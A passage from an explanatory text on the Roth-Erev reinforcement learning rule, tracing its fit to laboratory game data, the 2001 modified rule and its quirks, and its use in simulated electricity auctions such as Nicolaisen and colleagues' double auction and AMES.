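| Ochs | 3 | 2 | 8, re-matched at random | 560 or 640 |
| Erev and Roth | 1 | 2 | 10 | 500 |

The experiments differed in how much information players received and how they were paid. Two of Suppes and Atkinson's four experiments had identical payoffs, but only one group of players knew them. Ochs had his players set the mix of their next ten choices at once, so his 640 rounds amount to only 64 decisions.

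Erev and Roth measured a model's error by dividing each game into blocks of rounds and comparing how often people and the simulated model chose each action in each block. They squared the differences, then averaged them over blocks and then over games. If people chose an action 60 per cent of the time in a block and the model chose it 50 per cent of the time, the squared difference for that block is 0.1 squared, or 0.01.

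They used this measure in two ways. First, they found the parameter values with the smallest error over all the games, which shows how well a model can describe the data it was fitted to. Second, they fitted the parameters on all the games but one and then simulated the game left out. The second procedure is the fairer comparison with equilibrium theory, which has no parameters to fit.

The one-parameter rule, the basic rule with equal starting propensities, beat the equilibrium prediction on both. Adding recency and experimentation improved its predictions of games left out of the fitting. Letting players forecast their opponents' choices also improved prediction, so the gain from recency and experimentation does not show that they are the only additions needed to model people's behaviour.

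A game from a later study shows how equilibrium predictions can fail. In *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations* (2007), Erev, Roth and colleagues had pairs of people choose between A and B for 500 rounds and paid four cents for each win. In one game, player 1 wins 63 per cent of the time if both choose A, 17 per cent if both choose B, 8 per cent if only player 1 chooses A, and 1 per cent if only player 2 does. Player 2 wins whenever player 1 doesn't.

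In equilibrium, player 1 chooses A about 23 per cent of the time, because at that frequency player 2 gains nothing by favouring either action. Player 1's own winnings do not affect this figure. In the last hundred rounds, the nine player 1s chose A 54 per cent of the time. Their opponents chose A 22 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent in equilibrium. Against such opponents, player 1 won about 20 per cent of rounds with A and about 13 per cent with B. Someone who repeats actions that have won would keep choosing A often, as these players did.

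The twelve games of 1998 were not a random sample, and Erev and colleagues admit that this limits what can be concluded from them. Equilibrium predictions did much worse in the games that some experimenters had chosen than in the games that others had, so a researcher could have made equilibrium theory look weak or strong by choosing the right game.

The 2007 study therefore used 40 two-action games with randomly drawn payoffs. It scored each model by the number of pairs one would have to watch playing a game before their average behaviour predicted a new pair's behaviour as well as the model does. For the first 100 rounds, equilibrium scored less than one pair and simple reinforcement learning just over 37. For the last 100, equilibrium scored between one and two pairs, and reinforcement learning more than ten.

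These reinforcement models differ from the Roth-Erev rule, however, because they track a weighted average of past payoffs instead of a running total and choose with the exponential formula. The 2007 results therefore support learning from one's own payoffs more than they support the 1998 formula that most market modellers adopted.

### The fitted values and how far they reach

Market modellers often need parameter values, and those fitted to the 1998 data have the advantage of coming from human behaviour. The best overall fit was s(1) = 9, r = 0.10 and e = 0.20, but the rule also fitted well with any s(1) below 1,000, any r below 0.20 and any e from 0.02 to 0.30.

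Those ranges are wide. At r = 0.01, a payoff loses half its weight in about 70 rounds, and at r = 0.19 in about three. The data are compatible with traders who have either long or short memories. The 1998 study is therefore good evidence that the rule can track play in these games without careful tuning, but it gives little support for any one value of r.

The best-fitting values also nearly remove a feature that Roth and Erev had wanted, the power law of practice, under which learning slows with experience. At s(1) = 9, an agent's propensities initially sum to nine times her average payoff. With r at 0.10, the total levels off at ten times that payoff. Unless her earnings rise, the total can grow only slightly, so her learning hardly slows.

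Using the values in a market extrapolates them further. No player in the twelve games had more than five actions, while Nicolaisen and colleagues gave their traders 30 or 100 prices. The experimentation share is divided among all the unchosen actions, so the same e encourages each of them less as the number of actions grows. With e at 0.20, each unchosen action receives 20 per cent of the payoff when there are two actions, 5 per cent when there are five and about 0.2 per cent when there are 100. Even in the 1995 market, where real buyers could choose among some 200 prices, the simulation allowed only eleven.

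The experiments also left out private costs. Every buyer in the 1995 market valued the object at 1,000 tokens and the seller had no cost, so the same price was right for everybody. In a double auction, a seller whose unit costs 10 and one whose unit costs 15 need different prices, and buyers change their bids while the sellers learn. The closest either study came to this was the best-shot game in which people knew only their own payoffs, and it was the one game of the three in 1995 where the simulated responders fell behind the real ones.

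The players in both studies were laboratory subjects, not professional traders, and they played for small stakes or none. A win in Erev and Roth's own game paid 0.1 shekel. A professional electricity seller has more to lose from a bad price and usually knows a good deal about rivals' plants and costs before making a first offer.

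## Adapting the rule to a market

Unlike a laboratory game, a market has no short list of actions or table of payoffs. Before a simulated trader can use the Roth-Erev rule, the modeller has to decide which actions the trader can choose from and what number the trader adds to a propensity at the end of each round. The usual decisions are sensible, but they make one weakness of the three-parameter rule much worse.

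### Actions, price grid and reward

Nicolaisen, Petrov and Tesfatsion (2001), in *Market Power and Efficiency in a Computational Electricity Market with Discriminatory Double-Auction Pricing*, simulated wholesale buyers and sellers who submit a price and a quantity in every round. The traders learn only which price to submit. Each seller's cost per megawatt-hour is constant up to her capacity, so every unit sold above cost adds to her profit and she does best to offer her full capacity. Her possible actions are therefore K prices.

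When cost rises with output, a seller's offer needs more than a single price. Sun and Tesfatsion (2007), in *An Agent-Based Computational Laboratory for Wholesale Power Market Design*, describe AMES, an open-source test bed in which each generator reports a marginal-cost function every day, with a starting cost and a slope that need not be the true ones. In a later AMES study, *Co-Learning Patterns As Emergent Market Phenomena*, Li and Tesfatsion (2010) let each generator choose from ten starting costs and ten slopes, or 100 possible offers. Where generators could also understate their capacity, 30 capacity levels raised the number of offers to 3,000. The reported results are for day 1,000, by which time a generator could have tried at most a third of these.

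Longer price lists take more rounds to learn because, under the global form of the rule, the trader has to try each price separately. Nicolaisen and colleagues matched the number of prices to the length of the run, using 30 prices for 1,000 rounds and 100 for 10,000, enough to try each price about 33 or 100 times. They drew the prices at random from a range $40 wide, so neighbouring prices were about $1.33 or $0.40 apart on average.

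The range matters as much as the spacing. A seller could ask anything from her own cost to $40 above it, and a buyer could bid anything from her resale value down to $40 below it. The sellers' costs were $35, $16 and $11, and the buyers' resale values were $37, $17 and $12. A seller with a cost of $35 could therefore ask up to $75, although no buyer would bid more than $37. Only a twentieth of her range could bring a sale, and if her 30 possible prices were drawn uniformly, there was about one chance in five that none of them could. This does little harm in this market, since such a seller would not trade at the competitive price either. But even a seller with a cost of $11 could not sell at any price in the top third of her range.

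*Green power grids* (Mureddu, Caldarelli and colleagues, 2015) models the Italian balancing market, in which the grid operator buys last-minute changes in output from power plants. A plant offering extra output chooses its mark-up from 50 multiples of its production cost, ranging from 1 to 10, and its technical limits restrict how much it can offer. If the multiples are evenly spaced, the possible prices are about €9 apart for a plant with a cost of €50 and about €18 apart for one with a cost of €100. These price steps are coarse, but the same multiples suit plants with very different costs.

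All these studies use profit as the reward. In Nicolaisen and colleagues' auction, the price of each trade is halfway between the buyer's bid and the seller's ask, so a seller can earn more from the same ask on one day than on another. AMES generators add up their earnings over the 24 hours of a day, and Li and Tesfatsion subtract only the costs a generator could have avoided by not producing. Using revenue as the reward would be a mistake, because for the seller with a unit cost of 10, a sale at 12 brings in 60 per cent as much revenue as a sale at 20 but only a fifth of the profit.

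The simplest way to rule out losses is to restrict the action list. In Nicolaisen and colleagues' model, sellers can't ask less than their cost, buyers can't bid more than their resale value, and nobody has fixed costs. The worst result is then zero, so propensities never become negative and the modeller doesn't need to subtract a minimum payoff. The drawback is that a failure to trade, the most common bad result in a young market, also earns zero.

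### Two faults of the original rule

Under the three-parameter rule, a round that earns nothing, such as the seller's unsold offer at 20, leaves every probability unchanged. Even a hundred such rounds in a row would not make her less likely to offer 20 again.

Sales at other prices make the seller more inclined to ask 20, even if no buyer will ever pay it. With r at 0.10 and e at 0.20, each sale at 16 adds 0.3 to the propensity for 20. If the seller asked 16 and sold every day, the propensity for 16 would settle at 48 and the others at 3 each. She would still have a 5 per cent chance of asking 20 each day.

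Traders in a double auction earn nothing unless a bid meets an ask, so many offers on both sides fail in early rounds. In Deddy Koesrindartoto's simulated double auctions, traders kept a lasting probability of making offers that never led to a trade, and for some parameter values the markets stayed inefficient. Nicolaisen and colleagues credit him with making this problem plain to them.

The other fault is that learning stops at e = (K − 1)/K. For 100 prices that value is 0.99, which Nicolaisen and colleagues used in their runs of 10,000 rounds. For 30 prices it is 0.967, and they used 0.97 in their runs of 1,000 rounds. Under the original rule, as they point out, no trader would have learned anything at the first setting. At the second, traders would have learned slightly in the wrong direction, because a price that earned a profit would have received 3.0 per cent of it and every other price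 3.3 per cent.

Neither happened, because their program was not running the original rule. They stated that it was in the August 2000 and February 2001 versions of their paper. They then found that the code differed slightly from that rule, and in the April 2001 revision they presented the difference as a modified rule and explained its advantages. They had tuned r and e on this code, which probably explains why they chose values with which the original rule can't learn.

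### The modified rule

The difference lies in what the unchosen prices receive. Under the modified rule,

q_k becomes (1 − r) q_k + (1 − e) R for the chosen price

q_j becomes (1 − r) q_j + e q_j / (K − 1) for every other price

The second line no longer contains the profit. Each unchosen price gets back a share of its own propensity, so its propensity decays at a rate of r − e/(K − 1), while that of the chosen price decays at r. For the seller, these rates are 5 and 10 per cent a day. The table compares the two rules after her first day, with propensities starting at 9.

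| First day | Rule | Propensity of the chosen price | Propensity of each other price | Probability of the chosen price | Probability of each other price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks 20, no sale | Original | 8.10 | 8.10 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Asks 20, no sale | Modified | 8.10 | 8.55 | 0.191 | 0.202 |
| Asks 16, profit 6 | Original | 12.90 | 8.40 | 0.277 | 0.181 |
| Asks 16, profit 6 | Modified | 12.90 | 8.55 | 0.274 | 0.182 |

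A program for the original rule needs one new line, which multiplies each unchosen propensity by 1 − r + e/(K − 1). The check on the total also changes, because the new total should equal (1 − r) times the old total, plus (1 − e)R, plus e/(K − 1) times the sum of the old unchosen propensities. After the unsold offer, that is 40.5 + 0 + 1.8 = 42.3.

The penalty for a failure is mild, and it gets milder as the price grid gets finer. Each unsold offer multiplies the odds of the failed price, relative to any price the seller did not use that day, by (1 − r)/(1 − r + e/(K − 1)). With five prices this factor is 0.947, and 13 failures halve the odds. With 30 prices and the same r and e, halving them takes about 91 failures, but a run of 1,000 rounds allows an average of only about 33 tries per price. The modification therefore barely fixes the problem when the grid is fine and the parameter values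 come from the laboratory. With the values Nicolaisen and colleagues used for 30 prices, r = 0.04 and e = 0.97, about 20 failures halve the odds.

### What the new formula implies

Nicolaisen and colleagues argue that a profit will tend to raise the probability of the price that earned it. The formula gives an exact condition. The chosen propensity changes by the factor (1 − r) + (1 − e)R/q, where q is its value before the update, and the others change by the factor (1 − r) + e/(K − 1). The chosen price therefore gains ground only if

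(1 − e) R > e q / (K − 1)

At the start, with q = 9, the seller needs a profit above 0.56 to become more likely to repeat an ask, and every possible sale earns more than that. But the required profit rises with the propensity. Suppose she sells in a midpoint auction, asks 12 every day and meets buyers who bid 20. Each sale takes place at 16 and earns her 6, and the propensity for 12 climbs towards 48, where the required profit is 3. If the next buyer bids only 12, she earns 2, and the probability of asking 12 falls although she made money.

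The hurdle works like an aspiration level, the profit a person regards as good enough. It is unusual because each price has its own hurdle, based on that price's past earnings rather than on what the trader could earn elsewhere.

High starting propensities raise the profit that any price must earn to become more likely to be chosen again. Nicolaisen and colleagues' settings for 30 prices imply a starting propensity of 500 for each, which puts this threshold at about $557. In one of their markets, the best-placed seller earns $320 a round when everyone bids and asks truthfully. By the formula, a profit of that size would make her less likely to repeat the price that earned it until forgetting had reduced the propensities to below about 290, which takes some 85 rounds. During those rounds, she becomes more likely to choose the prices she has tried least.

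The formula also puts an upper bound of r(K − 1) on e. Above it, the factor for unchosen prices is greater than 1, and the propensity of a price that the trader leaves alone grows without limit. Suppose the seller reduces r to 0.01 and keeps e at 0.20. Then e is well above the bound of 0.04, and each neglected propensity grows by 4 per cent a day and would be about 50 times as large after 100 days. Profits soon become negligible next to propensities of that size, and since only the propensity of the price she has just used shrinks, she ends up choosing almost evenly among all five prices. A modeller who wants long memories and a short price list can easily run into this problem. Nicolaisen and colleagues' settings avoid it, because with 30 prices and r at 0.04 the bound is 1.16, which e cannot reach.

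Below the bound, the probabilities of the other prices fall towards zero while the seller keeps earning from one price. If she sells at 16 day after day, the probability of asking 16 is 0.77 after 20 sales, 0.95 after 50 and 0.996 after 100. By then she would ask 20 about once in 900 days, so if buyers became willing to pay 20 she would be unlikely to find out. Under the original rule, the probability of asking 16 levels off at 0.80, which is 1 − e, over the same run of sales.

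In the original rule, e is the share of choices that a trader with one successful price spends on the other prices. In the modified rule, e reduces the weight of each new profit and slows the fading of neglected prices, and nothing in the formula sets a minimum level of exploration. Copying e = 0.20 from Erev and Roth into the modified rule, as Nicolaisen and colleagues did in one of their three sets of runs, therefore does not carry over the 20% exploration rate.

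Later papers have changed the formula again, perhaps unintentionally. Mureddu and colleagues cite the modified rule, but their printed version omits the factor of 1 − e on the profit. It also separates the two cases by whether the grid operator accepted the bid, whereas Nicolaisen and colleagues' formula separates them by whether the action was chosen. Read literally, the printed version treats a rejected mark-up the same as the other 49. If the symbol m in the second case stands for the propensity, all 50 propensities change by the same proportion after a rejection, and the zero-profit fault returns. If m stands for the mark-up, as it does elsewhere in the paper, a rejection favours the highest mark-ups.

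They probably intended neither, since they describe e as weighting played and unplayed actions differently. Mureddu and Meyer-Ortmanns (2016) print the same formula in *Extreme prices in electricity balancing markets from an approach of statistical physics*. As in 2001, the program may differ from the printed rule, and only the code would show which rule produced the published prices.

Their starting propensities are also worth checking, because both papers set all 50 at 1, whatever the plant earns. If a plant's first accepted bid earned €500, the printed rule would immediately put about nine-tenths of the probability on that mark-up. Mureddu and Meyer-Ortmanns then have the agents update their propensities 3,000 times on simulated market conditions to find a bidding pattern, and hold the propensities fixed while measuring prices.

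### Exponential choice and temperature

AMES keeps the modified update but replaces the step that turns propensities into probabilities. Li and Tesfatsion give the formula, known as Gibbs-Boltzmann choice:

p_k = exp(q_k / T) / [exp(q_1 / T) + … + exp(q_K / T)]

T is a positive number called the temperature. At a very high temperature, all offers are almost equally likely whatever they have earned. As T approaches zero, the generator almost always picks the offer with the highest propensity.

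If the seller asked 16 on the first day and lost 12, the propensity for that price would be −1.5. The formula can handle this because exponentials are always positive. With T at 9, the probability of asking 16 again is 0.076. Allowing negative propensities is useful when a trader has unavoidable costs, such as a generator that pays a fixed cost on days when it sells nothing.

The modified update also gives sensible results when propensities are negative. If all five propensities were −9, breaking even for a day would raise the chosen price's propensity to −8.1 and the others to −8.55. The chosen price would then have the highest propensity, as it should, since breaking even is a good result for a trader used to losing money.

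The drawback of this flexibility is that T has to be set, and it is measured in money. After the seller's first sale at 16, the propensity is 12.9 for asking 16 and 8.55 for each other price. The probability of asking 16 again is 0.21 with T at 100, 0.29 with T at 9 and 0.95 with T at 1. If the size of payoffs changes, T has to change to match.

Li and Tesfatsion had run into this problem in an earlier study, where every generator started with propensities of 6,000 and a temperature of 1,000. They judged this unsatisfactory because generators with different costs and locations could earn very different amounts. In one set of experiments, they estimated that the most a generator could earn in a day, if it sold at its reported marginal cost, ranged from $111 to $233,428. With a starting propensity of 6,000, 100 offers, and the r of 0.04 and e of 0.96 that they used later, an offer must earn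 more than about $1,455 on the first day to become more likely to be chosen again. A first-day profit of $111 would therefore make the offer less likely to be chosen again, while a profit of $233,428 would put about 99 per cent of the probability on that one offer.

They therefore tied the starting propensity and T to each generator's estimated maximum. After a systematic search over the ratios of the starting propensity to that maximum and to T, they set these at 1 and 100 respectively for generators that choose what cost to report. A generator then starts as if every offer had already earned the maximum. If an offer earns less than about 24 per cent of the maximum in a day, it becomes less likely to be chosen. Earning nothing cuts its odds against any other offer by about 62 per cent, and earning the maximum multiplies them by about 21.

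Agents with such settings settle quickly once an offer pays well. Sun and Tesfatsion's test case also had five learning generators. Each had put a probability of 0.999 on a single offer by day 422, and they took 62 days on average. A modeller who wants broad exploration first and firm choices later can lower T as the run goes on. Tesfatsion describes a related method in which T falls by a fixed proportion each period until it reaches a floor.

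The best settings also depended on the action list. When generators could only understate their capacity, the best ratio of starting propensity to maximum earnings was 1/24 instead of 1. For the list of 3,000 combined offers, Li and Tesfatsion reused the values from the 100-offer case and left a separate search to future work.

They judged the settings in these searches by the earnings of all the generators together or, in the capacity experiments, of the one large generator that the market could seldom do without. Nicolaisen and colleagues instead adjusted s(1), r and e until each trader's distribution of prices had a single peak by the last round. These methods select traders that learn to earn more or to settle on a price, but neither compares the traders with people, so the evidence from laboratory games doesn't carry over to the tuned values.

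## A full market study, worked through

Nicolaisen and colleagues introduced the modified rule in a study of whether a trader's advantage comes from the structure of the market or from what the trader learns. They published enough numbers for a reader to redo most of the arithmetic, so this section follows the study from start to finish.

### The auction

In every round a clearinghouse ranks the buyers' bids from highest to lowest and the sellers' asks from lowest to highest, breaking ties at random. It pairs the highest bid with the lowest ask. The two trade as much as the smaller capacity allows, at the midpoint of their prices, and the clearinghouse matches any leftover capacity with the next trader in line. Matching stops when the best remaining bid is below the best remaining ask.

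Suppose one seller offers 20 megawatt-hours (MWh) at $4 per MWh, a second offers 10 MWh at $5, and three buyers bid $9, $8 and $7 per MWh for 10 MWh each. The $4 seller sells 10 MWh to the $9 bidder at $6.50 and 10 MWh to the $8 bidder at $6. The $5 seller then sells 10 MWh to the $7 bidder, also at $6.

Economists call this discriminatory pricing because each pair trades at its own price, rather than everybody trading at a single price as in a uniform-price auction. Under the midpoint rule, a buyer who honestly bids a high value pays more than other buyers do for the same electricity, and most of the study's results follow from that.

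The grid never limits trade, since any pair can exchange up to 100 MWh a round and no trader has a capacity above 40.

### Nine markets and two measures

There are three types of buyer, with resale values of $37, $17 and $12 per MWh, and three types of seller, with costs of $35, $16 and $11 per MWh. A side with three traders has one of each type, and a side with six has two of each.

Nicolaisen and colleagues varied two ratios separately. Relative concentration is the number of sellers divided by the number of buyers. Relative capacity is the total amount buyers can take divided by the total amount sellers can generate. Each ratio was 2, 1 or ½, which gives nine markets. They warn that studies of market power often let the size and number of firms change together, so nobody can tell which caused the result.

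They expected sellers to gain market power, and buyers to lose it, when buying capacity was large relative to selling capacity or when there were few sellers per buyer. They also expected total profits to be close to the maximum, and any missed trades to be the least valuable ones.

They measured market power separately for each side:

market power = (profit in the auction − profit at the competitive price) / profit at the competitive price

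A value of 0.5 means a profit 50 per cent above the competitive one. Market efficiency is the traders' total profit in the auction as a percentage of their total profit at the competitive price, which is the largest total possible. If efficiency is 100 per cent, one side can gain only what the other loses.

They ran each market 100 times with different random numbers and took both measures only from the final round. The results therefore leave out what the traders earned while learning.

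### Three settings for the learning rule

Every trader in a run used the same parameter values. The table gives the three settings, with the starting propensity of each price and the profit a price must earn in the first round to become more likely to be chosen again.

| Setting | Rounds | K | r | e | s(1) | Starting propensity | Profit needed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tuned runs | 1,000 | 30 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 1 | 500 | $557 |
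| Long tuned runs | 10,000 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1 | 500 | $500 |
| Human-fitted runs | 1,000 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 9 | 4,500 | $39 |

The human-fitted row is based on the assumption that these runs used the same price list and the same X, the average profit, as the short tuned runs, which had the same length. Nicolaisen and colleagues set X at 15,000 for the short tuned runs and 50,000 for the long ones, but in the richest of their nine markets, all the traders together can earn at most $940 a round. In practice, X only gave every price a large starting propensity.

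The first two settings were tuned until each trader's prices had a single peak, so traders under those settings favor one price by design. Both values of e are more than three times 0.30, the upper limit that Erev and Roth had reported for a good fit to people. Even the human-fitted setting matches people less closely than its label suggests. Nine traders share at most $640, so the average profit is about $71, and starting propensities that total 135,000 correspond to an initial strength of about 1,900 instead of 9. With r at 0.10, the excess wears off within about 100 rounds.

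At the start of a short tuned run, the threshold of $557 is out of reach even for Seller 3, the best-placed seller, whose cost is $11. The market has three sellers of 40 MWh each and six buyers of 10 MWh each, and all traders together can earn at most $640. Seller 3 can earn at most $520 in a round, and only if both $37 buyers bid their full value and it asks exactly $37. At first, every sale therefore makes Seller 3 less likely to repeat the price that led to it.

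Seller 3 still learns something in these rounds, because the propensity of a price that earns nothing falls more than that of a price that earns a profit. A profit starts to count in a price's favour only once the propensities have decayed far enough, which takes longest for small profits. For a trader that spreads its choices evenly in a short tuned run, a profit of $164 starts to count after about 160 rounds, a profit of $30 after about 380 and a profit of $5 after about 610. In a long tuned run, a $5 profit counts from about round 450, leaving more than 9,500 rounds.

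### What the traders achieved

The table gives the average efficiency in each market.

| Sellers, buyers | Capacity of each seller, each buyer (MWh) | Relative capacity | Short tuned | Long tuned | Human-fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3 | 10, 10 | ½ | 96.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| 3, 3 | 20, 10 | ½ | 86.9 | 94.1 | 92.1 |
| 3, 6 | 40, 10 | ½ | 85.5 | 95.2 | 91.8 |
| 6, 3 | 10, 20 | 1 | 96.3 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
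| 3, 3 | 10, 10 | 1 | 96.5 | 99.7 | 94.6 |
| 3, 6 | 20, 10 | 1 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 94.2 |
| 6, 3 | 10, 40 | 2 | 77.6 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| 3, 3 | 10, 20 | 2 | 91.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 3, 6 | 10, 10 | 2 | 96.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Efficiency in the long tuned runs never falls below 94 per cent. With 1,000 rounds each, the human-fitted runs are more efficient than the short tuned runs in six markets, equally efficient in one and less efficient in two, so tuning did not improve efficiency overall at that length. Nicolaisen and colleagues suggest that the number of rounds may matter more than the parameter values, and the tuned traders' slow start would help explain why.

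A market can be highly efficient even when much of the possible trade fails to happen. With three sellers of 20 MWh each and six buyers of 10 MWh each, the competitive quantity is 40 MWh. Half of this goes from the seller with a cost of $16 per MWh to the two buyers who value electricity at $17 per MWh. These trades are worth only $20 of a possible $540, so a market that lost all of them would still be 96.3 per cent efficient. In the short tuned runs, one of these two buyers never bought anything and the other hardly ever did.

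The price list caused part of the trouble. To trade with the $16 seller, a $17 buyer needs a bid between $16 and $17. With 30 prices drawn uniformly at random from a $40 range, the buyer has about a 53 per cent chance of having at least one such price, compared with about 92 per cent with 100 prices. These buyers learned to bid close to $17 in about a third of the human-fitted runs, and more often in the long tuned runs.

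The results supported neither prediction about market power. The next table shows the sellers' combined market power, with the range across the three concentration levels. The truthful column gives the result if every buyer bids its resale value and every seller asks its cost.

| Relative capacity | Everyone truthful | Short tuned | Long tuned | Human-fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1.67 | 0.46 to 0.55 | 0.19 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.80 |
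| 1 | 1.25 | 0.29 to 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.22 | 0.28 to 0.38 |
| 2 | −0.10 | −0.27 to −0.21 | −0.08 to −0.05 | −0.10 to −0.07 |

Sellers were expected to gain from a higher relative capacity, but they lost. The main finding is that the signs match those in the truthful column throughout. Nicolaisen and colleagues call the advantage a trader has when everyone is truthful its structural market power, and what it could gain by misstating its own value or cost while the others stay truthful its strategic market power.

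Their claim that the learners' results closely track the structural ones is misleading. Their structural figure for all sellers at a relative capacity of ½ is 0.56, close to what the learners achieved. But 0.56 is a plain average over sellers, counting those that never trade as zero, while the learners' figures come from the sellers' combined profit. Calculated in the same way as the learners' figures, the structural value is 1.67. With learning, the advantage kept its direction but was less than half as large.

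The failure of the prediction about concentration also needs qualifying. Nicolaisen and colleagues describe the effects of concentration as small and unsystematic, especially in the long tuned runs. At a relative capacity of ½, though, sellers in those runs had a market power of 0.19 when there were six of them and about 0.60 when there were three. The standard deviations are 0.32 and 0.38, so single runs overlap a lot. But the uncertainty of an average over 100 runs is a tenth of the standard deviation, which makes the gap of 0.41 about eight times the combined uncertainty. The gap is in the direction they predicted, because a market with six sellers has two with a cost of $11, which can undercut each other, while a market with three has only one. Concentration made no such difference at the other two levels of capacity.

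The result in the bottom row depends on how the competitive price is chosen. At a relative capacity of 2, any price from $17 to $35 balances supply and demand, and Nicolaisen and colleagues use the midpoint. Their figures for this row fit a price of $26.50, although the midpoint is $26. Truthful buyers would pay $25.25 on average, so buyers come out ahead only because the benchmark is higher. With a benchmark of $20, which also clears the market, the same trades would give sellers the advantage. The rows for ½ and 1 don't have this weakness, because their competitive prices can range only from $12 to $16 and from $16 to $17, respectively.

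Efficiency follows from the two sides' market power, so a reader can check the printed tables against each other, and some entries disagree. In the long tuned runs with six sellers, three buyers and a relative capacity of 2, buyers and sellers both have negative market power while efficiency is 100 per cent, which is impossible. Changing the buyers' figure from -0.07 to 0.07 would resolve the conflict. Nicolaisen and colleagues count this entry as the only case in the long tuned runs where the sign of the learners' market power differs from that of structural market power, so the signs probably agree in all of those runs. In the short tuned runs, the market-power figures imply an average efficiency of about 86 per cent, compared with the printed 91. That would make the short tuned runs look even worse next to the other two settings.

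### The case of Seller 3

Excess selling capacity can fail to help buyers when most of it belongs to sellers whose costs are above the competitive price. In the market with three sellers of 40 MWh each and six buyers of 10 MWh each, sellers have 120 MWh and buyers want at most 60. But the competitive price is $14, and 80 of the 120 MWh belong to sellers with costs of $35 and $16. Only Seller 3 can supply electricity at $14, and at that price it sells all of its 40 MWh and earns $120.

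If everyone is truthful, the clearinghouse first matches Seller 3 with the two buyers who bid $37. They pay $24, the midpoint of their bid and Seller 3's $11 ask, so Seller 3 earns $13 on each of 20 MWh, or $260. The two buyers with a value of $17 then take the other 20 MWh at $14, which adds $60. Seller 3's total profit is $320, compared with $120 in the competitive outcome, so its market power is 320/120 − 1, or 1.67. Each of the $37 buyers earns $130 instead of the competitive $230.

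Seller 3 can do better still by asking just under $16, the most it can ask without letting the next seller in. The prices rise to about $26.50 and $16.50, and Seller 3's profit to about $420. Similarly, a $37 buyer who bids just over $12, enough to stay ahead of the $12 buyers, would pay less than $12 and earn about $250, more than at the competitive price.

All of these traders learned to misstate their prices. By the last round, Seller 3 asked about $15 on average under every setting, the $37 buyers bid about $24, and the $17 buyers bid about $15. The two sides' misstatements largely offset each other at the midpoint, and Nicolaisen and colleagues say this is why no buyer overcame its disadvantage.

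The $37 buyers had lowered their bids by $13, while Seller 3 had raised its ask by only $4, so the moves did not offset each other completely. Seller 3's market power was 0.37 in the short tuned runs, 0.59 in the long ones and 0.63 in the human-fitted ones, corresponding to profits of about $164, $191 and $196. It earned more than at the competitive price but only 51 to 61 per cent of what it would have earned if nobody had learned to bargain.

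### Did the learning rule matter?

Nicolaisen and colleagues conclude that the structure of this market shapes behaviour so strongly that the precise form of learning hardly affects who has the advantage. The results did not depend on the rule's parameter values, which nobody knows well, but this agreement across settings is evidence about the auction and only weak evidence on whether the modified rule describes traders. The truthful benchmark, which involves no learning, gives the same signs, and any rule that leads traders to misstate their prices moderately, and about equally on both sides, would give them too.

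The choice of learning method affected efficiency. In an earlier study, Nicolaisen and colleagues ran the same nine markets with a genetic algorithm, in which traders copy and recombine the prices of more successful traders on their own side. Efficiency was only 51 to 74 per cent, because a seller with a cost of $16 gains nothing by copying one with a cost of $11. Tesfatsion draws the same distinction in the teaching slides *ACE Market Game Examples*, where efficiency depends on the type of learning and relative advantage depends on market structure.

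Guerci and Rastegar (2009), in *The role of information in multi-agent learning*, say the 2001 study showed that efficiency depends on market structure whatever the parameters. In that study's tables, however, the efficiency of one market rises from 77.6 to 100 per cent when only the learning setting changes, while relative market power stays the same.

In their own study, Guerci and Rastegar simulated two, three or four sellers competing to meet a fixed demand, under uniform pricing and under a rule that pays each seller its own ask. They used four quite different learning methods, none of them the Roth-Erev rule. With every method, paying sellers their own ask was more efficient when there were two or three sellers and made no difference when there were four. Comparing learning methods is a stronger test of robustness than varying r and e, and so more useful to a market designer.

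Nicolaisen and colleagues were cautious about generalizing their result. They attributed it mainly to the symmetry of the auction, in which buyers and sellers name prices at the same time, and expected learning to matter more under other rules. They cited one piece of evidence from people, Weiss's experiments, in which active bidding by buyers limited sellers' market power in an electricity market. They left open whether traders who form beliefs about each other could overcome a structural disadvantage.

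### Other markets built with the rule

Electricity has remained the main field for the rule. *Machine learning applications for electricity market agent-based models* (Kell, McGough and Forshaw, 2022) reviewed 55 papers published between 2016 and 2021. Two thirds used reinforcement learning, and Q-learning, the Roth-Erev rule and its variant were among the most common methods. About half of the 55 papers dealt with bidding strategies.

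The AMES experiments led to nearly the opposite conclusion from the 2001 study on whether learning matters. Li and Tesfatsion compared learning generators with generators that choose their offers at random, subject only to breaking even. The learners earned substantially more because their offers became correlated in ways that raised prices. They did much better with parameters tuned to each generator's situation. Only the sellers learned in these experiments, so there were no buyers learning to shade their bids and offset the sellers' moves, as there were in Seller 3's market. A modeller who lets only one side learn should therefore expect the learning rule and its parameters to drive the results.

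Mureddu and colleagues trained simulated power plants with the rule and compared the resulting hourly amounts and prices with data from the Italian balancing market in the winter of 2011–12. The simulated values matched the real ones for both increases and reductions in output. The match is encouraging for the model as a whole, but it can't be credited to the learning rule alone, because the model also includes the actual grid, the plants' costs and the limits on how fast each plant can change its output, all of which affect prices. A run in which every plant used a fixed mark-up would show how much the learning added.

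Mureddu and Meyer-Ortmanns used the same approach to estimate how more wind and solar power would affect balancing costs. When they raised the renewable share from 24 to 60 per cent of demand, typical daily costs hardly changed, but the chance of a cost above €3 million rose from about 4 to about 5 per cent. They kept all the existing conventional plants in each simulation, so the forecast doesn't account for any of them closing.

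Two studies apply the rule to the Russian day-ahead market, where traders submit bids for the next day's electricity. Rashidova (2017), in *Agent-based modeling of wholesale electricity market*, gave both suppliers and buyers the Erev and Roth algorithm. Prices could fall and buyers could gain at the sellers' expense, provided the learning traders could submit any bid. This agrees with the 2001 study in one respect, since buyers who can bid strategically can counter the sellers.

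In *Using a Modified Erev-Roth Algorithm in an Agent-Based Electricity Market Model*, Gaivoronskaia and Tsyplakov (2018) changed the rule for their model of the Siberian pricing zone. Their version accounts for the distance between prices, so what a trader learns about one price also affects nearby ones. They report that its results are robust to changes in the spacing of the price list, and that adding a constant to all payoffs makes no difference. Both properties would have helped in the 2001 auction, where a list of 30 random prices left some buyers without any bid in the range they needed. The price in their model also moved in step with the observed market price.

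## What recency and experimentation do to the outcome

Nicolaisen and colleagues changed r, e and several other settings together in their 2001 auction, so nobody can tell from their results which parameter had which effect. Under the original rule, the separate effects of r and e are simple enough to calculate.
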